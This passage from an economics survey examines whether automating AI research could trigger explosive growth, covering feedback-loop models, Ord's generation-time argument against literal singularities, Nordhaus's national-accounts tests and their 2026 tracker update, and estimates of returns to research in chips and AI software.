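With a ratio of one third, removing every human from research adds a sixth of a percentage point to annual growth, but it adds nothing if the population is constant.

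Growth could be much faster during the transition than in the steady state. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months for six years. Even with a ratio of one third, a permanent hundredfold increase in research effort, on top of the growth in capital, would eventually make technology ten times as advanced as it would otherwise be. Part of that progress might consist of machines that can replace people in production, in which case the temporary boost would lead to a permanent acceleration.

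The ratio of one third also comes from human research, and machines may do better. People can expand a research effort only by adding separate brains that communicate slowly, while an AI developer can build one larger system. Such a system might find useful combinations of ideas too large for one person to keep in mind. The average ability of researchers may also have fallen as the profession grew, whereas a company can run as many copies of its best model as it has chips for.

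Trammell and Korinek also give a reason to expect worse returns to research. Much technical knowledge comes from using things rather than studying them. If AI researchers need data that only ordinary economic activity produces, even a huge number of them will eventually have to wait for the economy to grow.

### When output pays for more research

An explosion becomes easier if machines also do part of the work of production. Aghion, Jones and Jones analysed this case with two equations, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

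Y ∝ A K^α

growth rate of A ∝ K^ξ / A^β

Here α is capital's share of income in production, and ξ is the percentage by which research output rises when capital rises by 1%. ξ equals λ if research is fully automated, and is smaller if people are still essential to part of it.

Once successive rounds of investment are added up, a 1% improvement in technology raises capital by 1/(1 − α) percent. The larger capital stock speeds up research by ξ/(1 − α) percent, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it by β percent. Growth explodes if

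ξ/(1 − α) > β

or, equivalently, if ξ/β is greater than 1 − α, the share of income that goes to labour. With returns to research of one third, labour's share would have to fall below a third, about half its present level. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation has the same threshold in another form: with a capital share of two thirds, doubling the machines raises output by about 60%.

Growth can therefore explode with returns to research far below one, but only if machines have also taken over much of production. This threshold is measured differently from the earlier one, because A now multiplies all inputs rather than labour alone. If capital's share stays at a third, returns above two thirds by the new measure are equivalent to returns above one by the old. The condition becomes easier to meet only as automation raises capital's share.

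Research also consists of many fields. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) modelled these as a network in which progress in one field helps the others. They used the model to examine claims that automated AI engineers could quickly overcome every remaining obstacle to automating everything else.

A simple version has two fields, software and chips. Improvements in either increase the amount of AI labour, which works in both. Suppose the returns to research are 0.6 in software and 0.5 in chips. Neither field could sustain an explosion alone. But a 1% increase in AI labour eventually improves software by 0.6% and chips by 0.5%, which together increase AI labour by 1.1%. Each round of improvement is larger than the last, so the two fields explode together.

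The full paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), adds an economic loop, in which higher output funds further research. Growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as task automation advanced fast enough. With so little automation elsewhere, the result probably depends heavily on how strong the software loop is.

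Forethought's earlier, qualitative paper *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. It gives about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. The chip production loop gets the highest odds, plausibly because building another chip factory does not depend on finding new ideas. These estimates are judgements, not results from the mathematical model, which was still unfinished at the time.

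### Multiplying along a loop and adding the loops

In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues give a general rule for such systems. They draw the AI industry as a diagram in which each arrow links two quantities and has an elasticity, the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. AI progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one.

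Their basic model has two loops. In one, existing algorithms directly make further improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the size of the next improvement by 0.4% through the direct loop. It also makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.2% to research output, so the second loop has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The two loops total 0.8. Because this is below 1, progress continues but its growth rate falls. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 0.2 rises to 0.35, the total reaches 1.1 and progress accelerates with no increase in staff or chips.

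Ord's exponent, 1 + λ − β, is a special case of this rule. It is the sum of the strength of the direct loop, 1 − β, and the strength of the loop through AI labour, λ.

Full automation of AI research is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration. Feedback loops can be strong enough while people still do part of the work, and a fully automated laboratory can slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises too fast. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively calculate that these loops are getting stronger but have not yet reached the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

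Money adds further loops. More capable AI earns revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Because several stocks now grow at once, adding up the loops around a single stock is no longer enough, but the principle is the same. Cunningham and colleagues show that the economic loops add to the loop through algorithms and can sustain acceleration without it. Revenue can mean world output or the sales of one AI company. A company can double its number of chips without affecting their price much, so the company-level loop can operate long before AI has a visible effect on GDP.

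*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds a similar threshold by comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the ratio of the first to the second is below one, the effects of an improvement weaken with each development cycle. The paper adds that companies that share their improvements can pass the threshold together even if none of them would alone. For example, an improvement might raise research by 0.6% at the company that made it and by the same amount at a rival. Such a loop would be weaker if companies kept their research secret and stronger if they published it.

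### Where a loop can weaken

The elasticities can change. If a necessary input stops growing, an elasticity that depends on it falls, which can bring the total from above one to below one. Cunningham and colleagues discuss several such inputs.

Human judgement could limit how much AI speeds up research. AI systems might write and run experiments faster than any person but still be poor at deciding which ones are worth running. People would then have to choose, and extra AI labour would become less valuable as proposals waiting for a decision accumulated.

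Experiments also need chips. If AI doubles the number of promising ideas but a company can test no more of them than before, research speeds up only to the extent that the company chooses better ones to test. AI researchers run on the same chips, so running more of them leaves less computing power for experiments.

Training compute can limit the gains from better algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until their level matches the amount of training compute. With compute fixed at 100 units, raising the level of the algorithms from 1 to 100 makes AI a hundred times more capable, but further improvements do nothing until the company obtains more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, less pessimistically,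 that companies may have looked for algorithms suited to larger runs because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, companies might look for different algorithms.

If good data is scarce, better algorithms could improve AI capability less. The evidence is mixed. Some researchers think most algorithmic progress has come from better data, while others think it has mostly let models learn more from the data they have.

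AI may also improve only part of the process. If training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power, cutting one step's use to almost nothing can at most double efficiency. Other improvements have low limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can help with the next obstacle.

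The condition for accelerating algorithms includes only the abilities used in AI research, not the broader ones that most paid work requires. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Ord's paper of August 2026 challenges the step from acceleration to infinity. With the usual formula, dA/dt = kAʳ, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a consequence of the formula and not of acceleration in general. His counterexample is:

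dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate here is log A, which gives double-exponential growth. The curve has no vertical asymptote (a date at which it reaches infinity) because successive doublings take times roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to an infinite total. On a hyperbola with r equal to 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total is finite. In general, when dA/dt = f(A), the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the current level of A to infinity, and the curve has a vertical asymptote only if this integral is finite.

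Such an equation could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, because they benefit slightly from having more colleagues. Ray Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the word "singularity", preferred this equation because it avoids infinity. But a change as small as replacing log A with (log A)^1.01 brings the asymptote back. Ord admits that on its own the equation would be just an interesting footnote.

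Ord's stronger argument is that each improvement takes time. The equations treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI system instantly produced a slightly better successor. In practice, people or AI systems must first design, train and test the successor. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time. If it is constant, no rate of improvement can produce an asymptote, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

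Suppose each AI system takes a year to build its successor, which has the builder's capability plus the square of that capability. From a starting level of 1, capability reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over five years. It stays finite at every date, whereas in the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after one year.

An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradox about completing infinitely many steps. Capability must also grow without bound. Ord proves that these two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for an asymptote.

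Two of his examples show that a small difference in how quickly the generation time falls can determine whether there is an asymptote. If it falls as 1/n, where n counts the generations, there is none, even if every generation multiplies capability by two to the power of its present level, but a fall of 1/n^1.01 produces one even if generation n adds only 1/n to capability. Solomonoff's version of the speed explosion meets the Zeno condition because every doubling of computing speed halves the time until the next.

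Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero. They range from seconds for rewriting the software around a model, to months for designing a better way to train one, to decades for developing a successor to the most advanced machines for printing chips. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would soon run out of useful changes.

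He considers it plausible that an explosion would go through phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over and the loop gets shorter, the growth rate climbs. Once the loop can't get shorter, growth settles at a much faster exponential rate, and then progress levels off as the technology approaches some limit.

That intermediate rate could be very high. If each cycle of self-improvement makes AI 10% better, monthly cycles would make it about three times as capable in a year, and weekly cycles about 140 times. Ord stresses that the lack of an asymptote does not make self-improvement safe, because even a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

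His objection therefore applies to the singularity that Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches within six years, if "singularity" means a literal infinity. It has much less force against Nordhaus's 20% threshold or self-sustaining acceleration, since neither requires an asymptote. The economic scenario depends most on how short the loops can get, and those through chip factories and power stations are among the slowest.

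Cunningham and colleagues' condition describes the strength of feedback at one time, and they acknowledge that this strength can change. Ord makes the stronger claim that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an asymptote. If monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and continues in that pattern, the level after t months is e^(0.05t²) times its starting value, which is finite at every date but exceeds a thousand times the starting value after a year.

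Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, although its accuracy has only reached 100%. The economic effect would be only that of a more reliable tool.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

The same concern about time applies within a single generation. Jones's equation allows for duplicated effort, but in it enough researchers can still make technology advance at any speed. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

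Trammell adds "parallelization technology," which is everything that helps researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, then limits useful research effort.

Whether and when an explosion happens depends on how fast those means improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the usual condition on λ/β still applies. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research can raise the growth rate but can't make it rise forever.

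AI research has two obvious limits of this kind. Some of the calculations in training depend on the results of earlier ones, so extra chips can run more experiments but can't finish a given experiment instantly. A million AI researchers would also need a million useful things to do, which requires them to avoid duplication and learn from each other's results. Machines may coordinate far better than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and need no training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain, which would raise the limit but not remove it.

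Identical copies also share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In time, developers might make AI teams more varied than human ones. Each AI researcher could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding more researchers. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual estimates cannot be used to show that one will happen or to predict when.

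Some growth theorists go further and suppose that research has a maximum speed. In their models, ideas do not get harder to find, but extra researchers barely help. Past data can't easily distinguish this view from Jones's, because the ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than either λ or β alone. If the ratio is one third, λ could be 0.9 and β 2.7, and a hundred times as many researchers would at first raise the growth rate about 63-fold. But λ could also be 0.03 and β 0.09, and the same increase in researchers would at first raise the growth rate by only about 15%.

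If technological growth has a fixed maximum rate, automating research only brings growth closer to that rate. Output growth could still accelerate through machines that build machines, so the limit rules out only one of the two routes to a Singularity.

### Inventions that arrive too quickly to pay

In another group of theories, the limit comes from the rewards for research. Models of creative destruction, which economists associate with Joseph Schumpeter, assume that a firm pays for an invention because it expects to profit until a better one replaces it. Suppose a new process costs $10 million to develop and earns $5 million a year. Ignoring interest, the firm recovers its cost only if no rival overtakes or copies the process for at least two years. If AI lets rivals do so within six months, the firm will not develop the process, even if its own AI researchers could.

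Many of these models assume that capital is the only input to research, but growth in them does not explode. Trammell and Korinek explain that the expected profit from an invention limits growth in such an economy, and that this profit would disappear if inventions arrived ever faster. Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which partial automation slows growth. In their example, technological development has two stages, and AI speeds up only one. Inventors in the other stage then have less time to earn a profit, so they invest less.

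This limit depends on costs as well as speed. If AI also cut the cost of developing the process from $10 million to $1 million, ten weeks of profit would be enough. The limit also depends on who does the research and why. Governments pay for much of it without expecting a monopoly, and a company that uses an invention privately to improve its own AI gives rivals less to copy. Trammell notes that AI researchers, unlike human ones, will presumably not leave to found competing firms, and that in some growth models this would speed up technological development tremendously.

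## Tests on national accounts data

National accounts, the official statistics behind GDP, also record how income divides between workers and the owners of capital, and what firms invest in. If machines had begun to replace workers, the change should appear in these figures, and Nordhaus checked them for the United States. In the 2015 version of his paper, five of his seven tests were negative and two positive. Extrapolating the two positive trends put growth of 20% a year about a century or more away.

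The tests look for signs that computing is taking a growing share of spending as it gets cheaper, which it must do to dominate the economy.

### The seven tests

The figures in the table come from Nordhaus's January 2017 revision.

| Test | What a Singularity predicts | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Spending shifts towards the goods whose prices fall fastest | 89 categories of consumption, from 1929 | Negative: spending shifted slightly the other way |
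| Productivity | TFP growth rises | 1890–2014, by decade | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital share | The share rises towards 100% | All income except labour compensation, 1948–2015 | Positive: up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital-goods prices | Capital becomes very cheap relative to labour | Prices by type of capital, 1960–2012 | Negative: apart from computers, prices fell fairly slowly |
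| Capital-output ratio | The ratio rises ever faster | Private capital relative to business output, 1960–2012 | Negative: the ratio fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–12 |
| Information capital | Its share of all capital rises towards 100% | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Positive: up from 4.6% to 10.1% |
| Wages | Wage growth rises | Real wages, 1960–2013 | Negative: growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–13 |

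The consumer test is less clear-cut than the table suggests. With all periods combined, a category whose relative price fell by 10% lost about 2% of its share of spending. Such shifts slowed total consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Between 1990 and 2013, categories whose relative prices fell tended to gain share, as a Singularity requires, but the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance. Internet services gained share very quickly in those years, but falling prices cannot explain the whole rise because many households were buying them for the first time.

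The capital share gave the more definite date. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes about 80%. If the share kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach that level in about 2100, give or take twenty years. His summary table rounds the time remaining to 100 years.

But his measure of capital income includes depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed. Some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing or measurement error, so he thought his estimate of the increase was probably an upper bound. He also did not know why the share was rising, and the cause may have little to do with computers.

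Information capital is further from dominating the economy. It includes information-processing equipment and intellectual property, mainly software and research. At its average growth rate between 1960 and 2012, its share of all capital would reach 80% in about 2150. But most of the increase came before 1990, and at the 1990–2012 rate, reaching that share would take more than four centuries.

### From the 2015 draft to the published article

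In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus moved wages and capital-goods prices to an appendix and replaced them with a direct test of the elasticity of substitution and a test for mismeasured output. Three of the six supply-side tests were negative, one was ambiguous and two were weakly positive. He kept the consumer test as a separate test, and it was also negative. In the article published in 2021, he proposed the same six supply-side indicators and again concluded that the Singularity is not near.

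The ambiguous test concerns the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, on which the whole model depends. Nordhaus's estimates for American business from 1948 to 2014 run from 0.66 to 1.12. When capital per worker and capital's share rise together, firms may be finding it easy to replace workers with capital, or technology may be shifting steadily in capital's favour. His estimates were slightly above one when he ignored the second possibility and below one when he allowed for it. Earlier studies also disagree, with estimates such as 0.7 for American manufacturing and 1.25 across many countries.

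He also calculated how easily information capital replaces other capital. For information-processing equipment, the elasticity of substitution was 1.57 from 1929 to 2015 but only 0.71 after 2000. This decline is evidence against a Singularity, although his method attributes every change in spending to prices.

Some of the data were old by the time the article appeared. In the replication archive, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), the capital-stock file dates from June 2014 and the productivity files from 2019. The published tests on capital therefore probably describe the economy before most of the recent progress in AI. The article's introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls the conclusion "tentative" and says the tests can give early warning signs.

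### The same tests in 2026

In September 2025, Trammell and Korinek reported that unpublished work updating the tests had not changed the conclusions. That work is probably the basis of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a web page that Trammell produces with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others. The accompanying paper is still to come, but the page describes the method and gives results, which the team updates monthly.

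The team keeps three of the 2021 indicators: productivity growth, the capital share and information capital's share. It drops the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It leaves out unmeasured productivity because no regular series exists, but plans to add one from the lab's GDP-B project.

The capital-output ratio is an unreliable test because a Singularity could push it either way. If machines keep improving, each dollar of capital produces more output, so the ratio falls. Nordhaus avoided this ambiguity by adjusting capital for quality. In his model, the adjusted ratio rises at first and then levels off, while the unadjusted ratio eventually falls by 10% a year. A falling ratio is therefore evidence against his scenario only if statisticians have measured the improvement of machines correctly.

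The tracker adds other indicators, for a total of twelve. The team estimates how far each one could move by chance around its 2010 level. A value at or above the 80th percentile of that range counts as mild evidence for an economic transformation, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. These are the ratings from 1 July 2026.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of nonresidential assets |
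| Mild | Information equipment as a share of nonresidential equipment; software as a share of software and research; ten-year real interest rate; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in TFP; growth in labour productivity; capital's share along the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry; growth in energy consumption |
| Contradictory | None |

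The team sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", but six of the twelve indicators are at or above the 80th percentile, where chance alone would put only two or three. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the indicators measure overlapping things and the method counts the mere continuation of a trend as evidence. The two indicators rated strong, the capital share and software and research, were both rising long before the recent advances in AI. They closely resemble the two tests that Nordhaus found positive a decade earlier.

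Information equipment has changed more, with its share of nonresidential equipment recovering to levels last seen in the early 2000s. In Nordhaus's figures, the share was about 24% in both 1990 and 2012, so the recovery is a change from the period he studied. But the earlier peak, after the internet boom of the 1990s, did not lead to a lasting acceleration.

The tracker has no series for wages or capital-goods prices, but we can infer something about wages from its other results. The average real wage, measured in terms of what firms produce, equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share of output. Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds no break in productivity growth, and labour's share is falling, so average wages on this measure must be growing more slowly than productivity. In Nordhaus's simulation, by contrast, wages rise rapidly.

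The most original indicators trace a product's cost back through its supply chain. Suppose a computer costs $100. Its maker pays $20 to its own workers, keeps $30 as capital income, and spends $50 on parts. If half of that $50 eventually goes to workers and half to capital, capital's share along the whole chain is 55%. At 100%, machines would be making machines without paid human labour anywhere in the chain.

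Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds this share flat or slightly falling in electronics. The highest share in any industry is also flat, and below the level it reached earlier this century. These industry shares are better evidence about the route to a singularity through machines that build machines than the capital share of the whole economy, which can rise just because rents rise. But the electronics share would also rise if a chip company raised its profit margin without automating anything.

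### Investment boom or productivity acceleration

Spending on data centres is now large enough to affect the national accounts. In *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware (2026) added up the four companies' spending plans after their first-quarter results. The $725 billion total is 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025 and a little over 2% of American GDP.

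GDP includes investment, so building a data centre raises GDP before the centre is used. The planned increase of $315 billion is about 1% of GDP. If the companies spent all of it on American-made equipment and construction, without displacing other investment, it would add about one percentage point to GDP growth in 2026. If they spent $725 billion again in 2027, that spending would add nothing to growth that year. To keep adding a point a year for a decade, annual spending would have to rise by another 10% of GDP over that period.

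The actual contribution to U.S. GDP is smaller because the companies also build abroad and import many of their chips. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so a $30,000 processor made in Taiwan and installed in Virginia adds $30,000 to investment and nothing to GDP.

An investment boom, such as one in data centres, can raise labour productivity for some years without faster technological progress. If the capital stock grows by 3% while hours worked stay the same, and capital's share of income is one third, output per hour rises by about 1% and total factor productivity (TFP) does not change. Each further addition of capital raises output by less.

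TFP is not the best test for every kind of Singularity. In the simplest model of machines that build machines, output can grow by 10% a year with no improvement in technology. TFP growth is close to zero because almost all income goes to capital, which also grows by 10% a year. The acceleration would be obvious in output and in output per hour. It would be more than an investment boom if returns on capital stayed high while the stock of machines grew much faster than the workforce.

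A boom in chips can also raise capital's share without making the owners of capital richer. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which $60 goes to workers and $40 to capital, including $15 to replace equipment that wears out. It then switches to equipment that wears out faster, which adds $5 a year to replacement costs and $5 to output. Capital's share rises from 40% to about 43%, but workers still earn $60 and owners still have $25 left after depreciation. AI chips become obsolete within years, while office buildings last for decades, so part of any further rise in the capital share could come from faster depreciation.

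### Output that the accounts miss

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that innovations from Silicon Valley were causing an explosion of productivity that official figures missed. Taking phone cameras as an example, Nordhaus estimated that the camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 and was as good as a separate one costing $100 to $200. People were also taking about twenty times as many photos as before. He put the extra value to consumers at roughly $25 billion a year in 2015, which is only about 0.1% of American GDP, and that gain had built up over many years.

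He also argued that the accounts can miss only some of the gains. If an airline uses badly measured software to fill its planes better, the extra flights still appear as airline output. The statistics then record the productivity gain under the airline instead of the software company, but the total for the economy is right. By his count, businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002. The accounts could entirely miss gains only from the 23% that consumers bought, equal to about 2.5% of GDP.

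He then supposed that statisticians understate productivity growth in those consumer products by ten percentage points a year. In the 2017 revision, he calculated that this would hide 0.025 points of annual productivity growth in the whole economy. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, ten times his figure. An understatement of 0.25 points would equal a quarter of the TFP growth he reported for 2000–14, so he was wrong to say that it hardly matters to the productivity slowdown.

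Even with the corrected figure, measurement error is unlikely to be hiding a Singularity. Statisticians would have to understate growth in those consumer products by 80 percentage points a year to hide a rise in economic growth from 2% to 4%, and by more than 700 points to hide a rise to 20%.

Nordhaus also looked for hidden gains in the productivity of individual industries. If information technology were improving much faster than the statistics show, the industries that use it would appear to become more productive for no recorded reason. Of the 34 industry groups he lists, 14 had faster productivity growth after 2000 than before, and 20 had slower growth. Fishing was among the industries that sped up most, which is hard to attribute to software. Computers and electronics had the fastest growth from 1987 to 2014, at 7.6% a year, well ahead of air transport, which was second at 2.7%.

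The method works best where output is easy to measure, as with steel or corn. Nordhaus acknowledged that it works less well in finance and health care, and AI may do a lot in these industries. If a hospital used AI to diagnose patients more accurately but the statistics counted only appointments, the improvement would go unrecorded. The error could therefore be larger for AI than for earlier computers, and his estimate from 2002 spending is not an upper limit on it.

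### How much warning the accounts can give

The tests suit a gradual shift towards information capital, because Nordhaus's model describes that process. Even for such a shift, extending a trend in a straight line can mislead. In one version of his model, capital starts with a third of income, the economy saves 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and the capital stock is three times annual output. As in his simulation, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Capital's share then rises by about 0.6 percentage points a year in the first decade, not much faster than it rose in the United States after 2000. At that rate the share would reach 80% after about 80 years, but in the model it does so in a little under 60, because the shift speeds up.

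It helps to read the tests together, because a capital share that rises for the model's reason brings visibly faster growth. In the same example, output growth starts at about 4% a year, passes 5% after ten years and is almost 7% after twenty. In the United States, the capital share rose while productivity growth slowed, so the rise probably had another cause. This is stronger evidence against the model than the distant dates are.

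The test results count against one particular model of a Singularity, as Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model*. He praised the tests for setting a good standard and asked whether anyone could find a simple Singularity model that fits the data better. Participants in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted the results as evidence against a Singularity soon. One objected that the method combines a small amount of fairly short-term data with strong opinions about how technology changes.

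Trammell and Korinek point out that a Singularity that began in research could leave few traces in the national accounts beforehand. If research makes up 3% of the economy and two thirds of its cost is salaries, replacing every researcher with AI would raise capital's share of national income by at most two percentage points, which is how much it rose every four or five years after 2000. The resulting inventions would show up in productivity only after firms had adopted them.

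Automation of production can also arrive without warning. In the model in which firms build robots only once equipment per worker exceeds a threshold, growth is steady and the capital share is constant until that point. Suppose the threshold is $500,000 and equipment per worker is $400,000, growing by 2% a year. The signs Nordhaus looked for would be absent for eleven more years, and then growth would begin to accelerate. Trammell and Korinek therefore argue that rapid growth will probably come at some point "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent". Nordhaus, by contrast, expected the decline of labour to "flash warning signals" in time for people to prepare.

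The hypothesis can still be tested. In the robot example, anyone who knew the price of a machine able to replace a worker could calculate how close the threshold was. If machines build machines, capital's share of income along the electronics supply chain should rise well before that industry is large enough to change GDP. The relevant data for a research-led explosion come from inside AI companies. Bond yields could respond earlier still, since they depend on what investors expect.

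How much a negative result should lower the estimated chance of a Singularity depends on how likely that result would be if one were coming. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance of a Singularity within twenty years, and thinks flat productivity today is 90% likely if none is coming. If flat productivity is only 10% likely when one is coming, because acceleration should be visible by now, observing it lowers the chance to below 5%. If it is 60% likely, because several routes to a Singularity give little warning, the chance falls only to about 22%.

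## Measurements of the feedback from AI to AI research

Whether automated research can keep speeding itself up depends on how much progress extra research effort brings and how much better AI adds to that effort. Economists have measured the first in other industries for decades. Most estimates for AI date from 2025 and 2026, and they fall on both sides of the threshold for an intelligence explosion.

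### How quickly ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity, defined as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. They found it falling everywhere they looked.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe the method in an earlier working paper with the same title. For the whole American economy, they measured technology by TFP. To count researchers, they divided spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This spending is mostly on research but also includes software, music, books and films. Spending of $1 billion at average earnings of $100,000 would count as 10,000 researchers. By this measure, research effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by nearly half. Research productivity therefore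 fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year.

Estimating the returns to research, λ/β, requires comparing this fall in research productivity with technological progress over the same period. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, so that λ is 1, research productivity falls by β% each time technology improves by 1%. The usual estimate of β for the whole economy is about 3, which makes λ/β about one third. With research productivity falling 5.1% a year, that corresponds to average TFP growth of roughly 1.7% a year.

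The estimate for computer chips is very different. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year for nearly half a century, while research productivity in the industry has fallen by 6.8% a year. Research productivity has fallen faster than in the economy as a whole, but progress has also been much faster. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2 and a ratio of about 5. If the ratio were the same for AI software, fully automating the research would easily produce an explosion.

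The ratio of 5 depends on measuring progress by transistor count. If the usefulness of a chip grew only with the square root of its transistor count, the same research effort would have produced half the growth rate, and the ratio would be about 2.5. AI raises the same problem because researchers can measure progress by the computing power saved or by what the systems can do.

Figures for the whole economy can also mislead because research productivity could stay constant for each product while researchers spread out over more products, making the total appear to fall. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied narrow fields. Productivity fell by about 5% a year in research on seed yields and at a similar rate in research on cancer and heart disease. In a broader but less reliable sample of firms, it fell in more than 85% of cases, by an average of about 10% a year. The aggregate estimate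 also leaves out foreign research, and TFP can grow without new ideas when workers move to better firms.

The number of researchers is also a poor measure of their ability, which may have fallen as the profession grew. The economists Ekerdt and Wu corrected for this and got a ratio of about three fifths instead of one third, which is still below one. Their correction implies that effort adjusted for ability grew only about five ninths as fast as the usual measure. But nobody can observe the ability of past researchers directly, so the correction depends on how one infers it.

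### Returns to research in AI software

Estimates for AI software are higher. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the ratio above one. Cunningham and colleagues note that even these estimates imply that progress would slow if research effort stopped growing.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made estimates at Epoch AI and explained why they don't trust them. They first measured research effort by the number of academic papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing, and compared it with how quickly the computing needed for a given result had fallen. Their central estimate was above one in all three fields and highest for language models, but the ranges of uncertainty were wide and, across the fields, included values above and below one.

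Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort because ideas cross between fields. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique called residual connections that owes much to work in computer vision. A count of language papers misses that work. Research output is no easier to measure. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant, although reasoning models may have raised it.

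Ho and Whitfill's second method used the research inputs of one company, OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so total research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency tripled each year. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of inputs gives about 0.96.

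An estimate so close to one can't settle the question. It also leaves out the people outside OpenAI whose ideas the company used. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise the ratio. For example, if efficiency doubles once while a company's own inputs double twice, the ratio is one half, but it is one if total inputs, including those of universities, double only once.

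Both methods measure how many AI researchers a company could run, but not how good those researchers are. Ho and Whitfill note that the true ratio could be higher if each new generation of AI is also better at research. The ratio could be lower if intelligence is the output that matters and it has grown more slowly than efficiency.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. People who expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone think enough clever researchers could get by with fewer or smaller experiments if they chose and designed them better. Sceptics reply that each idea eventually has to be tested in a large training run, so extra thinking soon stops helping.

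If computing has two thirds of the weight in research and the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers is exactly one, doubling the number of AI researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed raises research effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this divides the effective returns to research by three, which puts all their estimates below one. Their figure for OpenAI would fall from 0.96 to about 0.32.

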